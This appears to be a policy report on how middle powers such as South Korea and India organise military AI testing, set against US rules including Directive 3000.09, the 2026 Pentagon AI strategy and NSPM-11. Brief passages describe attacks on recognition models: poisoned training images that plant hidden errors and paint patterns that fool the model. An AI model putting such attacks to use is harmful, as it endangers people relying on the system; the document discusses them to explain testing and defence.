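# How Middle Powers Institutionalise Military AI and What It Means for Safety Norms

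## What defence AI bodies do and how military AI is tested

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in drone footage, steer uncrewed vehicles, sort intelligence or recommend targets. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from many examples instead of following hand-written rules. The United States, China and Russia get most of the attention, but India, South Korea, Israel, Turkey and many other states also build and buy such systems, and most have assigned a council, agency or command to manage them.

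The best-known rules for military AI are American and include the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive's January 2023 version calls for realistic testing and senior approval before fielding. It is hard to establish whether other states' defence AI bodies follow such rules, rewrite them or adopt them without applying them, because governments publish their principles but keep most of their test results secret.

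### Which states count as middle powers

"Middle power" below means a state with substantial military and technical capacity, other than the United States, China or Russia. Examples include India, South Korea, Israel, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Australia, Canada and Ukraine. The definition is deliberately loose because scholars have never agreed on a stricter one. *A Balancing Act*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, repeats an old description of the middle power as "a role in search of an actor".

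Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, distinguish four definitions of a middle power. The functional definition is based on what a state contributes to international institutions, the hierarchical on its rank in wealth or arms, the behavioural on its conduct, and the identity definition on whether its government claims the label. These definitions do not all cover the same states. Canada and Australia, the classic cases, usually rank between 8th and 15th in the world, well above the middle of 195 states, and scholars routinely leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran despite similar rankings. South Korea and Turkey have both claimed the title. Some scholars prefer to call India an "awkward power". Robertson and Carr do not include Israel among the six states they examine.

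They themselves advise retiring the term "middle power". It carries an assumption from the 1940s that such states work through international institutions and behave as good citizens, and they find that it no longer helps to tell these states apart or explain them. This matters for military AI because a definition that includes good citizenship partly assumes that middle powers will uphold safety norms, while a definition based on capacity leaves that question open.

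Writers on AI policy have revived the term "middle power" with another meaning. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) applies it to Europe, Japan and South Korea, which cannot match the United States or China across the whole chain from chips to applications. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* similarly applies it to countries with large military ambitions for AI but without the industrial base to own and control that chain. India and Turkey fit this description about as well as South Korea does. The description also points to a practical difficulty, because a ministry that rents a foreign model may have no right to inspect it.

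### Four jobs, and who holds them

A defence AI body may do any of four jobs. It may set policy by writing the principles and procedures that others must follow. It may develop systems or pay firms to do so. It may test systems, gathering evidence on how each one performs and judging whether it performs well enough for its intended use. It may also have the power to approve or reject systems.

States have divided these jobs in different ways. *The Very Long Game*, a comparison of 25 countries as they stood in late 2023 and early 2024, lists new units in India, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and plans for others in South Korea and Israel. Turkey instead gave the coordinating role to its existing defence industry agency, the SSB. Finland considered creating a new unit but decided against it. Most of the new bodies coordinate other organisations, so their existence is little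 guide to who can stop a bad system. The study also leaves open whether they will speed up adoption.

In India, several bodies share this work. According to Virk and Virk (2026), in *Certification of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the Defence AI Council gives guidance and the Defence AI Project Agency helps the armed services adopt AI. The state's military research organisation, DRDO, develops systems, and in 2025 it also presented guidelines for verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). Virk and Virk infer from open sources that the guidelines, which are not public, rely on internal checks without an independent audit.

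Ukraine, by contrast, concentrated this work in its Brave1 initiative, founded in April 2023. Brave1 brings firms and the military together, supports research and operational testing, and runs an online market where units choose among more than 1,000 products. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) report that products must pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or markets them. Few details of that review are public.

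Having one agency both develop and test military AI has advantages. Few people understand both weapons and machine learning, and developers fix faults sooner when they work beside testers. But an agency whose minister judges it by the number of systems it delivers has a reason to set a low pass mark or interpret ambiguous results favourably, even if everyone acts in good faith. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, or access to outside evaluators they trust.

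A strictly independent tester answers to neither a system's developer nor its buyer. Many testing arrangements meet only one of these conditions. In November 2025 the British defence ministry launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, developed with the firm Advai, to measure models against the ministry's benchmarks for reliability, robustness and security. The pilot helps the ministry check its suppliers but does not subject the ministry itself to outside scrutiny.

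### One drone, from requirement to update

The same recognition software may be used in both a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon system. Suppose a small drone has a camera and a model that picks out military vehicles. If the drone marks a vehicle on a screen and a soldier decides what to do, it is a decision-support system. If it carries a warhead and can select and attack the vehicle without further human action, it is an autonomous weapon system.

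Work begins with a requirement. Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to write requirements that testers can check and contracts can enforce before inviting offers. "Finds tanks" is too vague for either purpose. A better requirement would be "Marks at least 95 of 100 armoured vehicles at two kilometres, by day, on open ground, and wrongly marks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 100", which also lets users see the conditions it covers. At this stage, someone should also ask whether the job needs AI at all.

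In 2024 a group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, meeting unofficially, agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary by a Washington think tank, gives first place to using data from conditions as close as possible to real operations. Our drone's designers, like any others, would find such data hard to get because they have little chance to photograph enemy vehicles. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, accepts synthetic images as a supplement but calls for checks on where all data came from, who held it and how good it is. Such checks matter because an opponent who slips altered images into the training set could teach the model an error that ordinary tests would not reveal.

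In the laboratory, testers run the model on images that were not in its training data. They add fog, blur and camouflage, and they attack the model. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software meets its specification, but such proofs are hard to apply to machine learning, so testers rely mainly on simulation and trials, which provide only partial evidence. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) accordingly includes continuous and adversarial testing among its methods.

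Field trials test the whole drone with real crews. A model that did well on stored images may do badly with a vibrating camera, and a tired operator may accept every detection the system marks on the screen. The 22 practices include testing how people and the system work together, how the system handles rare and extreme situations, and what it does when something breaks.

**Legal weapon review** should run alongside this work. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. The duty covers study, development, acquisition and adoption, so a review that starts just before delivery is too late. Article 36 does not specify who must conduct the review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes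 that it can be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander, provided the reviewer knows the law and understands the training process and test results well enough to judge the weapon's effects.

Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that reviewers should state the conditions under which forces can use a system lawfully. For the drone, a reviewer might allow use in open country with no civilian traffic but never in a town, which would be more useful than a plain yes or no. The legal review can be no better than the tests it relies on. If nobody measured how often the model confuses a bus with a troop carrier, the lawyer has to guess which conditions would make its use lawful.

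More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but a 2019 count cited by Buchan found fewer than 20 states known to conduct reviews. Israel and the United States are not parties but review new weapons as a matter of policy. Buchan knows of no other non-party that does. South Korea is a party, but India and Turkey are not.

Lawyers disagree about how much this gap matters. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which bind practically every state, requires governments to respect and ensure respect for the laws of war. Buchan derives a duty to review from it, as do Goussac and Liivoja. Buchan thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it requires review only before fielding and only for compliance with the laws of war. Goussac and Liivoja see an advantage in Common Article 1 because its wording is not limited to "new weapons", so it also covers decision-support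 software and systems that change after they enter service. On either reading, a review applies existing law and does not settle how much human control a state should demand.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that the drone meets a stated standard. Aviation's long experience with certification is with software that gives the same output for the same input. Virk and Virk point out that nobody can test a learned model exhaustively, and that its performance may drift as its surroundings change. They say India has no military authority for certifying the safety of AI in aircraft. One workable answer is to certify a system for particular tasks in particular conditions.

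A commander, an official or a minister decides whether to field the drone, meaning to let forces use it in operations. This decision is separate from certification. A government may field an uncertified system in wartime because the alternative is worse, or may out of caution hold back a system that passed every test.

A supplier's update can introduce new errors. Suppose the enemy starts welding cages over its vehicles, and the firm retrains the model to recognise them. The model now recognises caged tanks, but it also mistakes lorries with roof racks for tanks more often, for reasons no engineer can readily trace. The 22 practices include continued checks on whether a fielded system still meets its goals, and a new search for hazards before it moves to a new setting. The law is less clear, because Article 36 applies to "new" weapons without defining the word. Goussac and Liivoja treat it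 as an open question when a modification requires another review.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the drone completes 300 trials without a failure. Write *p* for its true failure rate per trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

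For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%. Testers need about 3,000 such trials to support a rate below 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to roughly 1.6%.

Medicine uses the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A system with a perfect record can still do a fair amount of harm. If the drone films 5,000 civilian vehicles in a week and wrongly marks 1% of them as targets, it produces 50 false targets.

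O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule, from a statistics textbook, gives three conditions for using it: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Military use makes the first and last hard to meet. Three hundred frames from ten flights are not 300 independent trials, because frames from one flight share the same light and ground, and often the same vehicles. In the worst case, the testers have only ten independent trials, and the rule gives a bound of about 30%.

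The probability of failure changes with terrain. If only 20 of the 300 trials took place in snow, they support only the claim that the failure rate in snow is below about 15%. The 300 trials support no estimate of the failure rate in cities, where none took place.

Adversaries are worse than bad weather because they search for ways to make the model fail. A paint pattern that fools the model may be so rare that it never appears in 3,000 trials. Once an enemy discovers it, every vehicle in a column may carry it, and the failure rate in those encounters could approach 100%.

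Strictly, a software update resets *n* to zero. Testers should rerun old recordings, which they can do quickly, but this will reveal only the faults that someone thought to record. New field trials take longer. A range that manages ten independent trials a day needs 300 days to complete 3,000, whereas Goussac and Boulanin report that opponents in Ukraine can cancel a technical advantage within months. At that pace, a version would leave service before testers had gathered the evidence for a 0.1% failure rate. Armies can respond by narrowing the permitted use, keeping a person in the decision or accepting more risk. To judge a claim that a system is "tested", one needs to know the version, the test conditions and the number of independent trials.

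### How a safety norm spreads, or fails to

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how states should test, control and use military AI, whether or not it is law. Norm diffusion is the spread of such an expectation from one state to others. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) describes the standard account, in which a few promoters propose a norm, a critical number of important states accept it, and it then becomes habit. States may join because they believe in the norm, or because following a powerful state is easier than standing apart.

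In the simplest case, copying, a state takes over another's text or institution with little change. The evidence for copying is close similarity in wording or structure, together with dates showing that the original came first. *The Very Long Game* describes South Korea's planned defence AI centre as explicitly modelled on American and British units. This is an example of copying an organisation, and separate evidence is needed to establish whether South Korea also copied test standards.

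In localisation, a state keeps the core of a foreign norm and adapts the rest to its own interests and institutions. The result would likely be a recognisable principle, such as reliability, with different thresholds or a different approving authority, and a domestic body that applies it. Without that body, the rewritten principle would have no practical effect.

Decoupling means adopting a norm on paper without changing practice. Sweijs and Romansky use "norm signalling" to describe a government professing a norm to improve its reputation or gain a place in international discussions. Decoupling shows mostly in what is missing, such as a budget for testers, a procedure that cites the norm, or a system delayed or rejected because of it. More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 states are known to review weapons, which looks like decoupling on a large scale.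 This evidence is imperfect because the count is from 2019 and some states may review weapons without saying so.

Norms can also change through practice, when repeated use alters what others regard as acceptable without anyone writing a new rule. Signs of this include officials elsewhere citing the practice as a precedent, or buyers no longer asking for evidence they once required. This differs from decoupling, in which a government still claims to meet the old standard and conceals its shortfall, because once the norm has changed the government no longer sees anything to conceal.

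Secrecy makes all of this harder to observe, and a copied norm and a decoupled one can look identical in published documents. Sweijs and Romansky suggest that open-source reporting can fill part of the gap. The labels also fit single requirements better than whole states, because a government may copy an American principle on reliability, localise the rule on who approves a weapon, and ignore its own promise to retest after updates.

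## The United States framework and its changes up to 2026

A reader needs the exact wording and date of an American requirement to tell whether a state has copied, adapted or ignored it. The Pentagon and the State Department wrote most of the relevant texts between 2020 and 2023. Since 2025 the Pentagon has halved its operational test office and told officials to treat some slow approvals as a risk. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons.

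### Principles, plan and toolkit

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for all of the Pentagon's AI, whether or not it forms part of a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, restates them:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and people remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
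- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

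The reliability principle is the most useful to testers because it ties testing to a stated use. None of the five principles sets a pass mark, names a tester or gives anyone the power to stop a system.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 assigned tasks to named Pentagon offices under six headings: governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. In November 2023, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office added a voluntary toolkit, a set of online checklists covering a project from first design to monitoring in service. For weapons, however, the 2023 directive makes consistency with the Pathway a condition of senior approval.

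### Directive 3000.09: definitions and tests

The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and the second in January 2023. The directive binds the department's own staff, but it is not a statute, so a later administration can change it without congressional approval.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US framework classifies weapons by what the operator decides, not by how advanced the software is. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

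If the vehicle-spotting drone described earlier carried a warhead, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon when a soldier picked one tank on the screen for it to hit, even if software found the tank, ranked it first and steered the final dive. It would be autonomous if the soldier ordered it to destroy any tank in a valley. A model of tank does not count as a "specific target group", a term the directive uses only for a discrete group such as a particular tank formation or flotilla.

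The directive does not cover the drone without its warhead. It also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and every system that is not a weapon, including most decision-support software. This gap has become more important. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that American forces have used language models to help identify likely targets in the war with Iran, and that a mistaken strike on a girls' school, reportedly caused by outdated data, drew scrutiny to the practice. Whatever part a model played in that strike, the directive has no testing rule for software that only recommends targets.

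Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on how it is intended to be used. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to weapons that could operate fully autonomously but enter service as semi-autonomous because doctrine prescribes that use. A new manual could change such a weapon's category without any change to its code. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category without new approval, but this safeguard relies on commanders to apply it.

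All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them, must go through verification, validation and realistic trials, including a search for unexpected behaviour. The trials should show that the weapon works against opponents who adapt, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and stops or asks for instructions when it cannot. After an update, testers must check that critical safety features still work, and the Pentagon's operational test director decides how much retesting a new operating state needs.

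The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing to "ensure" that weapons behave as intended, whereas the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording reflects more accurately what trials can prove, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but gives no figures. It also defines minimising failure as keeping unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

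### Directive 3000.09: approval, exemptions and waiver

Autonomous weapons need a senior review in addition to the tests unless they are exempt. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the 2012 version, the same three officials decided at both stages, and the military member was the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

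At the first review, the officials look for a design that lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", an account of the risks to people and objects that are not targets, a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check for realistic testing, adequate operator training, a way to reprogram the weapon quickly, plans to monitor it in service and a completed legal review. The requirements for rapid reprogramming and monitoring were new in 2023.

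A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The Pentagon has to judge whether a drone retrained to recognise tanks fitted with protective cages meets that description, and outsiders cannot see how it decides.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review and go through ordinary procurement channels:

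- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, and that target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as a jammer does.

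The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also removed from the list of exemptions the 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be unable to choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. A drone built to pick its own targets once jamming cuts the link would now seem to have an autonomous mode, so it would need the senior review. In effect, officials may approve a design that the 2012 exemption excluded.

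In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 clause lacks that limit, although another paragraph still obliges the services to review each weapon's legality. In both versions, a waiver removes the requirement that three senior officials confirm that the testing has been done, but the duty to test remains.

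The directive bans no type of weapon. In War on the Rocks, a former official from the office that rewrote it described how widely people had misread the 2012 version. Campaigners suspected a secret stock of killer robots, while many inside the Pentagon thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who led the rewrite, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants binding international limits, agreed that little had changed and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, but accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process. A state that used the directive as a model would get a procedure for deciding which autonomous weapons to field, but very little guidance on which to refuse.

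### The 2023 Political Declaration

The State Department turned much of this into an international text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented a first draft in February 2023 and a revised version that November. The Declaration is not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states by late November 2024.

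The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers all military AI, including decision-support systems, and lists ten measures. Armed forces should adopt principles for responsible AI. States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, minimise unintended bias, and ensure that personnel take appropriate care. Their defence staff should be able to audit methods, data and documentation. States should also train users to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Systems should have explicit, well-defined uses, undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout their service life, and have safeguards such as a way to switch them off.

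Much of the Declaration's wording comes directly from the 2020 principles, so any state that endorsed it has endorsed American language. The Declaration leaves out the more demanding parts of the directive. It names no approving officials, requires no second review before fielding and has no rule on waivers. It also does not call for independent testers or for states to publish results. A government can therefore endorse the Declaration sincerely and still have no one with the authority to stop a bad system. The February draft had also called on states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text left that out.

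### Fewer testers and a new meaning for "responsible AI"

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. The office sets testing standards, approves the test plans of major programmes and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, but the armed services run most trials themselves. It is the closest the American system has to an independent tester, although its director works for the secretary whose department buys the weapons.

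In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to cut its staff from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. In his memorandum, he called some of the office's work redundant and not required by law, and put the saving at more than $300 million a year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the following year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The military services can still test as much as before, but fewer people outside them will examine the plans and results.

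The Pentagon, which has used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025, set its new priorities in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive its requirements. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production, but cheap drones often fall below the threshold for a major programme.

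The strategy also requires the chief digital and AI office to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In that time, testers running ten independent trials a day could at best show that a model's failure rate is below about 1%. That may be acceptable for office software or a first draft of an intelligence summary, but it would be weak evidence for a model that helps choose targets.

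Another section of the strategy redefines "responsible AI". In the 2020 principles, "responsible" referred to the judgment and care of the people who build and use a system. The 2026 section, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", is about the content of models and the terms of contracts. It rejects models with ideological "tuning" and calls for benchmarks of objectivity. It also requires the Pentagon to use models free of supplier policies that may limit lawful military applications, and requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Hegseth did not repeal the five 2020 principles, but their standing is unclear because the strategy orders the chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

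The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came into dispute over the contract clause. Anthropic's terms barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 it rejected contract changes that would have removed those limits. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should have no say over what the military may lawfully do. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and the company sued. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented.

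Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had serious arguments. An elected government has a better claim than a private firm to decide how its forces fight, and a commander cannot plan around software that a supplier may withdraw. On the other side, Anthropic's terms were stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, because the directive does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons. An "any lawful use" clause leaves the law and the directive as the main limits, and the president ordered a rewrite of the directive five months after the strategy.

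### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. NSPM-11 also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

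The memorandum requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification across national security agencies, gives them 120 days to submit standard methods, and proposes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It gives much less detail on the new directive. The directive must support the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit a general policy that includes both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making systems reliable and controllable, so it could become either stricter or looser and still meet the memorandum's terms.

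The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. Tan still described the rewrite as pending in late July, and as of early December no version later than the January 2023 text is publicly known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without releasing it. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public. Any new directive's provisions on testing, approval or waivers are therefore unknown.

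### The case for speed and the case against

The Pentagon argues that delay also leads to deaths. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race, and NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The war in Ukraine partly supports the Pentagon's argument. Jamming there disrupts drones that depend on a pilot, which makes autonomy more valuable, and countermeasures appear so quickly that, if approval is slow, a safe weapon may no longer work by the time it is delivered. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 promises faster adoption with robust, controllable systems and clear accountability.

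Rules can also become outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may need replacing after six months. CSIS wants a new definition that treats the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, the directive could cover some of the targeting software it now leaves out.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, put the opposing case to Hegseth in a letter a week after NSPM-11. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, including in countries that host American forces. The United States might then lose its bases or overflight rights, which would give an adversary a reason to cause such an incident deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He also asked whether allies are briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory.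 Gallego was writing about a text that did not yet exist, so he could identify risks but not show that the Pentagon had accepted them. The digital-rights group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite, and told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Troops have good reason to avoid a drone that may hit them. But that incentive works only if someone measures the drone's reliability before troops receive it, and the office that oversees those measurements has lost half its staff. The incentive is also weaker for failures that harm other people than for those that endanger the operator.

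The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that the appropriate level can vary with the system and the situation. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text does not require this, though the official may have been describing current practice. A state that copied the directive would therefore not be adopting a rule that a person must approve every attack.

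Counter-drone policy shows how the emphasis on speed works in practice. In late September 2026 Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Approval to connect tested systems to military networks should take days or weeks instead of months. A corrected version followed in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Officials must now record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Legal reviews continue, but the published accounts mention no similar reporting requirement for approvals given too quickly. These memoranda deal with defence against drones and do not change the rules for every autonomous weapon.

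The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations. Officials want to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of 2026. A command that bought and used drones would combine jobs that the directive now divides among several offices.

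Congress is considering writing parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, which Liang summarises, would make the 2023 review process a statutory requirement and set criteria for testing. Weapons would need human supervision, a means of stopping them and records of how they selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. The operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, would check performance. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate provisions. If they became law, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the requirements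 they cover.

### Five questions for any state

Readers can compare the American system with others, and with its earlier form, by asking five questions: whether there is a duty to test before fielding, who tests, who approves, whether someone can waive the rule, and what the government publishes.

The United States has been more open about its rules than about the results of its weapon reviews. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new directive, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. Congress has since secured more information for itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires a yearly report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and notice of any waiver. These requirements may let legislators notice a weakening of the rules that foreign governments and the public cannot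 see.

The 2026 answers below rest on the last public version of the directive, and an unpublished rewrite could change any of them.

| Question | January 2023 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty to test before fielding? | Yes, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Most decision-support software falls outside the directive. | Yes, under the same text. NSPM-11 adds a general duty to test AI, while the January strategy treats some testing as a "blocker". |
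| Who tests? | The services and agencies that develop the weapons. The operational test office sets standards and approves the plans of major programmes. | The same bodies, but the test office has about half its former staff. |
| Who approves? | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding. Exempt weapons go through ordinary channels. | The same officials. The new command's powers are undecided. |
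| Can someone waive the rule? | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent military need. | Yes, with notice to Congress. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive requirements that are not in a statute. |
| What does the government publish? | The directive and the principles, but not reviews of particular weapons. | The 2023 directive, the January strategy and NSPM-11. No new directive is public, and reports on approvals and waivers go to Congress. |

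## The view that middle powers borrow from Washington: South Korea

On this view, an ally that expects to fight beside American forces will end up with American rules for military AI, whether or not its officials agree with them. In CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim write that American and British work on AI for defence and cybersecurity could set technical and policy standards for allies. They also warn that South Korea's lack of a solid framework may make it harder for the country to share information and operate with its partners.

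Suppose, for example, that a South Korean unit flies the vehicle-spotting drone and an American artillery crew fires at what it finds. The crew needs detections in a format its computers can read. It also needs to know what a confidence score of 0.9 means and under what conditions the Korean testers measured it. If their categories or scores differ from the American ones, the Americans must repeat the tests or ignore the drone. The United States has a much larger force, so South Korea is more likely to adapt. Joint exercises can reveal the mismatches. The fixes can then become specifications in procurement contracts, and officers trained in shared doctrine come to expect them.

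South Korea should be an easy case for the view that middle powers borrow from Washington, because it hosts American troops and plans to fight alongside them under a combined command. If American test standards have not spread there, alliance ties are unlikely to spread them to states with looser links to Washington. But the argument is weak where it assumes that compatible systems must meet the same test standards. Two systems can exchange target coordinates without having passed the same tests, so they need common formats but not necessarily a common pass mark or a similar approval process.

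### South Korea's defence AI bodies

The clearest case of borrowing is the Defense AI Center, modelled on American and British units. The ministry opened it in April 2024 inside the Agency for Defense Development, the state weapons laboratory in Daejeon. According to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*, about 110 civilian and military staff work there on teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, software that helps commanders follow a battle, and military uses of civilian AI. The centre's published tasks do not include approving or rejecting weapons.

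South Korea's defence ministry is responsible for military AI policy. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the Republic of Korea listed a Data Policy Division created in 2022, a Defense Data and AI Committee created in 2024, and a Defense AI Policy team created in 2025. It called the committee the ministry's highest decision-making body on the subject. Some of the rules are older than these bodies. *Force Development for Defense Data in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Bae, 2024) dates the ministry's directive on managing and using defence data to 2021.

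In November 2025 the defence minister chaired a review of AI projects with about 30 officials, including the vice chiefs of the armed services. The Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) describes plans for an AI "policy staff" to support the minister and an AI "combat staff" to assist commanders. Both appear to be software assistants, which would make the combat staff a decision-support system. The government's national AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), also calls for a chief AI officer for defence and much faster procurement. It puts AI's development cycle at three to six months, compared with ten years or more to acquire a traditional weapon.

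The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys South Korea's weapons, and the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality checks them. A DAPA spokesperson told Majumdar for *Smart forces* that the agency was seeking AI for surveillance, reconnaissance, command and control, and crewed-uncrewed systems.

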